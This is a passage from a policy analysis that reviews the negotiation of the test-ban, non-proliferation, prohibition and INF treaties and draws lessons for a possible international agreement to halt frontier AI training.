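- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not ratified parties. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

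Of the five governments that pressed hardest for the strict clause, only Britain has ratified the treaty and stayed in.

### India's block in August 1996

The Conference on Disarmament's consensus rule also covers procedural decisions, so India could stop the Conference from even forwarding the text. India had two main objections. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their weapons within ten years, since a test ban alone would preserve their lead. It also refused to let other states make its ratification a condition for the treaty's entry into force. In July, Ghose said that countries insisting on India's inclusion in the list of required ratifiers "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

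India's motives were mixed. According to later reports, the government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party that held office for 12 days in May 1996 authorised nuclear tests but had no time to carry them out. India probably would not have signed any test ban that the nuclear powers could accept. But on 8 August Ghose proposed that the treaty enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, with no link to disarmament, and warned that India would block consensus if entry into force still required India's ratification. The clause therefore probably led India to try to block a treaty that it would otherwise have stayed out of.

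India first refused to let the committee adopt the treaty. Ramaker then persuaded it to accept a procedural report without the treaty attached. When the full conference met to consider that report, India, supported by Iran, also blocked it from going to the General Assembly. On 22 August Pakistan proposed sending the report "for information", and Egypt suggested that the conference's president send it with a letter, but both attempts failed.

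In a speech of thanks shortly before the meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador, Alain Guillaume, asked the conference to issue the treaty text as one of its official documents. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later in New York, Australia asked the General Assembly, which decides by vote, to take up the treaty, and attached the Belgian document to its resolution. The resolution had 127 co-sponsors, over two thirds of the UN's members, which discouraged attempts to amend the text.

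On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Ghose declared that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later". The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and 71 states signed that day.

India's open use of the consensus rule delayed the treaty by only 19 days. The rule did more harm earlier, when Britain, Russia and China used it to get the strict clause. Most members wanted a more flexible clause, and a conference deciding by majority would probably have adopted one. But Ramaker feared that the talks would start over if any nuclear power rejected his draft. Because the text was finished, the Assembly could get around India's veto by voting on it, but no vote could make India or any other state ratify.

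### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna the following March. Their main task was to build the treaty's monitoring network in time for entry into force. The commission grew into the CTBTO, whose *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations had met all their technical requirements.

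Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, 20 stations detected the explosion, although the network was only 60% complete.

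In 1976, 18 years before the treaty talks opened, a group of scientific experts began working on how countries could exchange and use seismic data, at the insistence of non-nuclear states. Johnson considers the design of the monitoring network the most multilateral part of the negotiations. States without large laboratories pressed for a shared data centre to help them interpret the measurements, because raw data alone would have left them dependent on American analysts.

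The treaty is an encouraging precedent for an AI halt because states paid for a verification system and put it into operation while the ban had no legal force. But most of the monitoring stations are in states that had no plans to test nuclear weapons. Chip registers, by contrast, would be useful only if the United States and China, the two countries with the most to hide, took part from the start.

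The CTBT system still lacks on-site inspections, which become available only when the treaty enters into force. In early 2026, the American government alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, notes in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the seismic data are inconclusive. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Conference on Disarmament that the network registers very small events but cannot establish the origin of all of them, and that the treaty's drafters meant inspections to help with such cases (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

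### How far the testing norm depends on the treaty

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, so three of the five nuclear powers had stopped before the talks opened. Computer simulation later gave them less reason to start again. Floyd therefore gives the treaty too much credit by attributing the norm against testing to verification.

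The treaty's influence is easier to see in the behaviour of France and China. Both kept testing during the negotiations, finished their programmes in 1996 and then signed. They evidently expected the treaty to constrain them, even though China has never ratified it.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the treaty, and no signatory has openly tested since it opened for signature. Some of that good record is due to selection, since a government planning a test has a reason not to sign. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, so something other than a signature restrains them, perhaps fear of sanctions or of each other.

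The treaty's legal force has mattered less than one might expect. After the Senate rejected the treaty, Clinton promised to continue the American moratorium on nuclear tests (ADST 2016, an American archive of diplomats' recollections), and later presidents kept to it. But a moratorium is easier to abandon than a treaty, and since 2023 both Russia and the United States have moved closer to abandoning theirs.

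In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The US energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions. Late that year, Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Neither country had openly resumed testing by late 2026. In September 2026, Kimball said in remarks for the Arms Control Association that the US government had taken no active steps that year, but that he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

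There were also some signs of restraint. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) said that China supports the treaty's aims. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to American and Chinese nuclear sites. Such visits could partly replace the inspections that the treaty cannot yet provide. In November, Floyd warned that a new test could set off a "domino effect", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's Chinese service (*《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”*, 2026).

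Floyd's warning suggests that each nuclear power refrains from testing mostly because the others do. The treaty gives them a common definition of what they are refraining from, and the network lets them detect most tests. If the United States resumed testing, neither the treaty nor the network would be likely to hold the others back for long.

### A failed process or a failed clause

The universal process can be read as a failure. It took 32 months to produce a text, compared with ten days in Moscow, and it tied the test ban to rivalries in South Asia and the Middle East. Thirty years later, the treaty has still not entered into force.

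Johnson defends the other reading, that the process produced a good treaty with one disastrous clause. She points out that treaties with easier conditions have entered into force quickly and then drawn in reluctant states. A rough way to check her argument is to see which of the formulas proposed at the time would have brought the CTBT into force with the same ratifications.

| Condition for entry into force | Who proposed it | In force by 2026? |
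| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 ratifications | Japan | Yes |
| 60 ratifications | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 65 ratifications | India, in August 1996 | Yes |
| 75 ratifications, as a fallback after five years | Ramaker, in June 1996 | Very probably |
| 40 ratifications, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
| All 44 listed states | Ramaker's final text | No |

By the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified, so any of the simple thresholds would have been met. This supports Johnson on the legal question. The clause is also hard to blame on the large number of negotiators, because its main sponsors were three nuclear powers that would have helped write the treaty under any procedure.

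But a better entry-into-force clause would not have brought in the United States and China, the two most important absentees. The US senators who voted against the treaty in 1999 worried about cheating and the reliability of American weapons, not about Article XIV. Johnson can reply that a treaty already in force would have put more pressure on them, which is plausible but impossible to test. Without American and Chinese ratification, inspectors would still have no right to visit Nevada or Lop Nur.

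The route that Moscow reportedly suggested would have had the same problem. If the five nuclear powers had written the treaty alone and required all five of them to ratify it before it took effect, it would still not be in force today, because the United States and China have not ratified. An AI halt agreement could not solve this by setting a low ratification threshold, since a halt that bound 65 other countries would not cover most frontier training.

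## The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968: a superpower draft and the grievances it left

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids every other party to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote its central articles in private, showed other governments an unfinished draft in August 1967, and spent about ten months deciding which of their requests to accept. Other governments therefore had more say than in 1963, when most states received a finished text, but less than in the open negotiation of the CTBT. The NPT talks took about 21 months. The treaty has been in force since 5 March 1970 and has 191 parties, many of which have complained about its terms for decades.

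### Two governments write the core

Ireland began pressing for a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in 1959. By the mid-1960s the main obstacle was a dispute over West Germany. The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO allies would own and crew together, and the Soviet government objected to anything that brought West Germans closer to nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents, this plan was fading by August 1965. Washington and Moscow could then start submitting drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which they chaired jointly.

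The breakthrough came in private talks in the autumn of 1966. The fullest account is a confidential history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which led the American side and, unsurprisingly, viewed the result favorably. Gromyko, still the Soviet foreign minister, said the treaty should list what it prohibited and leave out what it allowed. The Americans could then assure their allies that existing NATO arrangements were legal, and the Soviets did not have to endorse those arrangements. By December the negotiators had tentative wording for the first two articles. Nuclear powers would not hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them, and the other parties would not receive or make them.

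The American government had told its allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly attacked the chief American negotiator, William Foster. The Germans accepted written American interpretations of the treaty only after months of discussion. These stated, for example, that the United States could keep stationing its own nuclear weapons in allied countries. Foster gave the interpretations to the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, in April 1967. Roshchin replied only that one side's interpretations did not bind the other. The agency believed that an outright Soviet rejection would have wrecked the treaty.

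Agreeing on inspections took even longer. The United States wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that states did not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Six West European countries already had their own inspectors through Euratom and did not want a second set. The Soviet government objected that under Euratom allies would be inspecting each other. On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank. The drafts were separate because Moscow had declined to present a joint one. On 18 January 1968 they filled the gap with wording that let the Euratom countries negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

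The superpowers had therefore needed about three months to agree on the two central articles and another thirteen to produce a complete draft. Much of those thirteen months went on satisfying American allies who were not part of the negotiations. A US–Chinese agreement on AI chips would affect allied suppliers in much the same way, so it would probably also take longer than expected for talks between only two countries.

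### What other states won

After August 1967 the two chairmen faced what the agency's history calls "an avalanche of amendments". They accepted some and refused many others.

| Request | Main supporters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More help with peaceful nuclear technology | Mexico | Accepted in revised form |
| A separate article on disarmament | Mexico | Accepted, without the mention of a test ban |
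| Explicit mention of nuclear disarmament in that article | Sweden | Accepted |
| Review conferences every five years | Sweden, West Germany, Romania, Spain | Accepted, if a majority of parties asks for one |
| A limited term | Italy, West Germany, Japan | 25 years, then a conference to decide on extension |
| Amendments that bind only the states that ratify them | Many non-nuclear states | Accepted |
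| The right to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering | Brazil, India | Refused |
| An end to producing nuclear material for weapons | India | Refused |
| Compulsory inspections in the nuclear powers | India | Refused |

Washington and Moscow made concessions on promises and procedures but refused every request that would have limited their own arsenals. The disarmament article is the best example. Burma, India and Romania wanted specific measures, and Mexico proposed a milder text that mentioned a comprehensive test ban. The superpowers agreed only to a promise "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. This promise became Article VI, which has no deadline. Mexico had more success on the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The August draft gave parties a right to take part in exchanges of this technology, and the revised article also obliged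 the more advanced parties to cooperate.

The two governments also resisted pressure for a strict rule on entry into force. They wanted the treaty to take effect once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. West Germany also wanted to require ratification by a majority of the 50 countries with nuclear reactors, and Italy wanted to require it from states with advanced nuclear industries. Both feared being bound while a neighbour or competitor stayed free, and the same reasoning led to the CTBT's 44-state list 28 years later.

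The superpowers dealt with part of this fear privately. Foster suggested that they discuss which important states were joining before either ratified, and Roshchin told him that Moscow would wait for West Germany to ratify. The Soviet Union agreed to ratify on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed, and West Germany did not ratify until 1975. Because the condition was private, Moscow could relax it when it no longer seemed worth the delay, which nobody could do with the CTBT's list of required ratifiers. The 1968 method is worth considering for drafters of a halt agreement who want certain states to join before it takes effect, but it works only if the original parties trust each other to wait.

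### The rush to a vote

In 1966 Pakistan persuaded the UN General Assembly to call a conference of states without nuclear weapons. Both superpowers saw the conference as a threat to their own talks. They could not stop it, but they got its sponsors to postpone it to August 1968, and they set out to have the treaty signed by then. In the winter of 1967–68 the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov warned American officials that the non-nuclear states were ganging up on their two governments, and that the two had only a month or two left to agree. The prospect of a rival multilateral forum probably sped up the bilateral talks.

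The two governments submitted a joint draft on 11 March 1968, and the Assembly took it up on 24 April. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, the United States planned to isolate India and other countries close to having a bomb from the "overwhelming majority" that had no prospect of building one. The states in that majority had also signed the 1963 test ban without giving anything up. But on 13 May the American and Soviet delegations counted the likely votes and found only 60 to 80 supporters among 124 members.

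They then agreed to make what the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called "cosmetic changes". These included a paragraph on the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and a new version of the article on peaceful nuclear explosions, both based on Mexican proposals. The delegations also warned a group of Latin American diplomats that it would be dangerous to open the negotiations to 124 states. The small concessions won the revised resolution a lot of support, including 20 more sponsors, 13 of them Latin American. Some African governments, however, resented American pressure to endorse a treaty that South Africa was not prepared to sign.

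On 12 June 1968 the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained. On 1 July, 62 countries signed it in Washington, London and Moscow, and the American, British and Soviet governments again served as joint depositaries.

### One rule for five states and another for the rest

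The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no other country can qualify. The treaty requires every party except these five to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. The American and British governments volunteered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors, but in 1967 the Soviet government refused to allow any inspections on its territory. Each nuclear power that joins can also veto amendments, as can each member of the IAEA's board.

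US President Lyndon Johnson defended this arrangement on the day the drafts appeared. In his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967), he argued that the question was whether governments would agree to "prevent a bad situation from becoming worse", and no longer whether some countries had nuclear weapons and others did not. Many governments accepted this reluctantly. Italian officials complained of second-class status, and Brazilian officials called the treaty an affront to their sovereignty.

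A halt on AI training would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop too, but it could still preserve their lead. If the limit were low enough to prevent anyone from repeating the training of existing models, as in the MIRI draft, countries without such models could not catch up while the halt lasted. Their governments could reasonably compare the halt with the NPT.

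### India's refusal

India was a member of the Geneva committee throughout the negotiations, and its complaint was about the treaty's terms rather than about being excluded. Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission and opposed building a nuclear explosive, told an American official in April 1968 that he could support the treaty if the superpowers froze their arsenals, states facing nuclear threats received stronger guarantees, and the same rule on peaceful nuclear explosions applied to everyone. A treaty that included these terms would have been easier to defend as fair.

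Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had given the Canadian envoy a different reason four months earlier, after he warned that a refusal to sign might lead Canada's parliament to review its aid to India and its help with nuclear energy. According to the American embassy's report, she replied that India had to keep the option of a bomb open, with China at its back and Pakistan nearby. On 18 April 1968 a cabinet committee decided against signing, a decision the Americans attributed to domestic politics. India conducted what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974.

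India's objection to an unfair treaty is hard to separate from its wish to keep the option of a bomb, because both led to the same decision. A stronger disarmament article might have helped Sarabhai argue for the treaty, but it would not have removed the threat from China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and was not going to sign. Pakistan would not join without India, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did.

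States that did join came to complain most about the disarmament article. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, so the nuclear powers have not ignored the promise. But most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and the United States and Russia arranged much of it between themselves. Their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, New START, expired in 2026.

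Non-nuclear states once had strong leverage because the NPT's first term ended after 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers promised to finish a test ban by 1996 and reaffirmed their commitment to disarm. They finished the text of the test ban on time, but have faced no treaty deadline since. States invited to join a halt agreement on the promise of later benefits should notice how much bargaining power the non-nuclear states lost when they made the NPT permanent.

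### Members, holdouts and the bombs nobody built

The NPT's near-universal membership is the strongest evidence against the claim that its unfair origins would ruin it. The UN counts 191 parties, including almost every country that objected in 1968. West Germany, Italy and Japan joined in the 1970s, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile in the 1990s. Objectors sometimes joined after a change of government, as Australia did. In 1968 its prime minister, John Gorton, did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons for 25 years, and officials at its atomic energy commission were confident they could build a bomb at short notice. Australia signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1973, after the opposition Labor Party won power.

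Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than officials feared. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire them, and in 1964 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency worried that the number of nuclear powers could reach ten and then possibly 20. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But countries with an incentive to build them may not have planned to, so the forecasts exaggerate how many the treaty can have stopped.

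Researchers disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. The Norwegian analysts Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard, whom the National Security Archive quotes, thought that without it there would have been many more than nine nuclear-armed states. The political scientist Etel Solingen put more weight on whether leaders expected a bomb to help them stay in power, and Australia fits that explanation well. According to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, nuclear technology spreads when suppliers compete for customers, and the great powers hold it back by restricting sales. The treaty may have made such restrictions easier to justify, so this explanation does not rule out the others.

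The holdouts fall into groups with quite different motives:

- France and China stayed outside until 1992, although the treaty had reserved them a place among the recognised powers. France told the General Assembly in 1968 that it would not sign but would behave as if it had. The Chinese government denounced the draft as American and Soviet collusion against China.
- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. They could now enter only by disarming, unless the parties amended the treaty.
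- North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In 1968, a US State Department analyst foresaw something like the North Korean case. He warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", the point just before building a bomb, and then withdraw from the treaty. Withdrawal requires only three months' notice and an explanation. A party to an AI halt agreement could likewise buy chips and build data centres while the agreement was inactive, then leave shortly before it was activated.

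South Africa built a few bombs in secret, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. Of all the states that joined as non-nuclear parties, only North Korea has left and built a bomb. The refusal to recognise new nuclear powers probably helped limit the spread of weapons, because it denied those states a reward for building them, but it also gave India, Pakistan and Israel a permanent reason to stay out.

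### The case for superpower collusion

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, also describe the treaty as collusion, though without China's outrage. They argue that it worked because the superpowers behaved like a cartel. Both had learned that new nuclear powers disrupted their alliances. France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after its first test, and China became a rival to Moscow. The superpowers therefore had a common interest in stopping more countries, including their own friends, from acquiring nuclear weapons, and were willing to coerce some of them. But coercion took so many resources that it was feasible only if most states complied voluntarily, and the treaty's offer of peaceful technology and disarmament talks helped to achieve that.

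Coe and Vaynman support this with a history of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and with data on how they reacted when states failed to join or comply. The American agency's account fits their argument. Washington lobbied West Germany, Italy and Australia, Moscow lobbied Romania, and their delegations counted votes together. The two governments were still cooperating in 1977, when Soviet officials told the American government that South Africa appeared to be preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. Pressure from Washington and other capitals stopped the test.

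The cartel also had large gaps. The United States tolerated Israel's bomb from about 1969. In the 1980s it kept giving Pakistan aid despite strong evidence of a weapons programme, because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Superpower pressure was least reliable where it clashed with another important interest. A record of whom the superpowers punished cannot show how many countries would otherwise have built bombs, so the conclusion that the regime substantially reduced proliferation depends partly on accepting the theory.

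If Coe and Vaynman are right, a bilateral-first agreement needs support from other states as well as two powers willing to enforce it. Other states' requests in 1967 and 1968 delayed the treaty, but meeting some of them made enforcement easier because fewer states had to be coerced. An AI halt would similarly have to offer most countries something they wanted. Washington and Beijing would also have to put pressure on their own partners, which is hard to count on given their present rivalry. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, still sees good reasons for the great powers to cooperate on nuclear policy, but warns of a three-way arms race among them.

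### The prohibition treaty of 2017

After decades of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm, a large group of non-nuclear states wrote a treaty without them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans possession by any party, with no exception for a privileged class of nuclear states. Its supporters negotiated through a UN conference that could decide by vote, so no single government could block the treaty the way India had blocked the CTBT in Geneva. After about four weeks of meetings, the conference adopted the text on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, once 50 states had ratified it.

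None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), and none has joined it. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states behind the treaty and reports that its first review conference produced nine decisions. The talks could move quickly because the governments with weapons to give up had stayed away, so their speed is a misleading guide to multilateral talks on an AI halt.

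Still, the new treaty gives its members a forum that the nuclear powers cannot control and a standard for judging those powers. It also shows that resentment of the NPT's terms did not fade as membership grew. Most of the states involved have stayed in the NPT, so they can protest without giving up the protection they get from their neighbours' promises not to build bombs.

### The 2026 review conference

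At the review conferences that Sweden and others won in 1968, the parties argue about whether the nuclear powers have kept their promise. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward because he saw there was no consensus.

A dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 review conference. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that a later draft had dropped language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Those facilities had been open to IAEA inspectors, and Israel is not a party to the treaty.

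The five nuclear powers disagreed bitterly about Ukraine, China's arsenal and nuclear testing, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to a comparison of the versions in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the cuts included passages on a successor to New START and on promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The negotiators also deleted a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle the five powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. That statement was close to the bargain that non-nuclear states thought they had made in 1995.

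Commentators disagree about why the conference failed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Goodman better explains why there was no document, since the American delegation said it had been ready to accept the final draft and Iran had not. But that draft contained so little on disarmament that adopting it would not have settled the older grievance. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

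After the meeting, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the parties' legal obligations do not depend on these conferences. She also warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their side of the bargain regardless of what happened to Article VI. Nearly all of those countries have done so thus far. The next review conference is due in 2031.

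## Two US–Soviet starts: intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons

In the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated two disarmament agreements without other governments. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, but no outside country ever adopted its ban, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. A 1990 agreement on destroying chemical weapons never took effect, but it helped advance a universal convention that now has 193 parties.

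### Six years of talks, nine months of drafting

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The dispute that led to it began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided both to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to offer negotiations.

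Formal talks opened in late 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. The Soviets wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French weapons counted in the Western total. They walked out in November 1983, and talks did not resume until March 1985, as part of a negotiation that also covered long-range weapons and missile defence. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the Soviet government announced on 28 February 1987 that it would settle the missile question separately. The Americans presented a draft treaty four days later, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the final text on 8 December. As with the test ban in 1963, the drafting went quickly once one side had changed its position.

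American negotiators, after consulting NATO, insisted on a strictly bilateral treaty. This excluded the British and French arsenals, but allies could still obstruct an agreement. In 1987 the Soviets demanded that the treaty cover the American warheads on 72 West German missiles, and the Americans refused to include a third country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute in August by promising, outside the treaty, to dismantle the missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. An ally with large data centres could similarly make its own declaration to match a US–Chinese halt on AI training.

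The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, less than six months after it was signed. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. In 1963 Khrushchev had refused even two or three inspections a year, but under the treaty each side could at first make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and could keep inspectors at the gates of one missile plant on the other's territory.

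The American concession was smaller than it looks. Anderson and Nelson (2019) explain in *The INF Treaty* that American commanders in Europe were generally satisfied with the nuclear forces they already had. The new missiles were there mainly to reassure allies. The United States spent $10 billion on them and gave them up after a few years.

### No provision for new members

None of the 17 articles of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lets another state join. The treaty took effect when the two governments exchanged ratifications, either could leave on six months' notice, and amendments needed the agreement of both. It gained new parties only because the Soviet Union broke up. The United States treated twelve of the former Soviet republics as successors to the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine actively helped carry it out. Even this succession required new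 arrangements on costs, entry points for inspectors and communications links.

The missing clause hardly mattered in 1988. Anderson and Nelson report that analysts then counted only eight countries that needed little or no foreign help to produce missiles with a range above 300 km. The United States and six allies had agreed in April 1987 to restrict exports of missile technology. These controls probably delayed several programmes, and Argentina and Brazil abandoned theirs in the 1990s.

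But other countries have deployed intermediate-range missiles. In *RIP INF*, the former American diplomat Steven Pifer lists South Korea, North Korea, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Israel, and notes that China has produced hundreds. All eight are much closer to Russia than to the United States, so Russia regretted the treaty before the United States did.

### The appeal of 2007

In 2005 Russian officials suggested that Russia and the United States end the INF Treaty together, but Washington refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* In 2007 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Gates describes the conversation in a memoir cited in the Congressional Research Service's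 *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). In October 2007 President Putin instead proposed a worldwide ban on intermediate-range missiles.

The American government agreed to support the idea, and the two countries presented a joint appeal at the UN General Assembly on 25 October. The text, in the United Nations' *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (2007), invited other countries to discuss making the treaty's ban worldwide. They would renounce these missiles and destroy any they had. The appeal included no draft treaty and offered nothing in return. The United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day* (2007), a summary of that morning's meeting, records no later speaker responding to the appeal. Their silence is weak evidence of a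 lack of interest, because they had come to discuss other subjects, but no country joined in the years that followed either.

Russia took the proposal to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2008. The Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on eliminating intermediate and shorter range missiles, proposed by Russia* (2008) clearly requires states to stop producing the missiles and destroy existing ones. It leaves inspections, the definition of missile types, amendments and entry into force "subject to an agreement". This is strangely thin, since Russia and the United States already had a detailed treaty whose inspection rules they had used for 13 years. The Conference was also a poor choice of forum. It had failed to agree even on a programme of work in 2007 (UN Geneva, 2008), and its consensus rule gave a veto to China, India, Pakistan and Iran, all of which would have had to give up missiles.

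The Arms Control Association thinks Moscow did not pursue the proposal seriously. A more energetic campaign would probably have failed too, because the proposal was a poor bargain for the countries that would have had to give up missiles. The United States and Russia had already destroyed their missiles of this type, so they had none left to trade. They would have kept their intercontinental missiles, submarines, and ship- and aircraft-launched cruise missiles.

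China would have given up much more. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019), a journalist asked Fu, the ministry's head of arms control, about an American claim that 80 to 90% of China's missiles fell within the banned range. Fu neither confirmed nor denied it, but pointed out that such missiles could not reach the American mainland and that the United States was superior in sea-based and air-launched missiles. Another Chinese spokesman, Geng Shuang, said that China opposed making the treaty multilateral.

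### Russian cheating and Chinese missiles

The treaty's final crisis was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained that Russia had hidden the violation by splitting up its tests. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. An AI developer could similarly try to evade a cap on training by splitting one large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

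In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied it and later said that the missile flew less than 480 km. It also accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles, a charge that Pifer thinks may have had some merit. Much of the American evidence is secret, but NATO's leaders concluded in 2018 that a Russian violation was the most plausible explanation. The treaty's commission met twice, in 2016 and 2017, without resolving the dispute. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that Russia had to destroy the missile.

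In October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russia's violation of it and China's absence from it. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

That day, Esper called the withdrawal a direct result of Russian violations (*Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, 2019). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible", the Arms Control Association reported. *The US breaks free of its nuclear treaty with Russia to focus*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, argued that China was Washington's real target. Fu dismissed both explanations as pretexts and said the United States simply wanted to build missiles.

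Russia's breach was probably the more important cause of the American decision. Without it, the United States would probably not have left the treaty in 2019 because of China alone. Washington spent years asking Russia to comply, and as late as December 2017, when China already had its missiles, a senior State Department official called the treaty a pillar of international security. That same year, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that the United States could counter China with sea- and air-based weapons.

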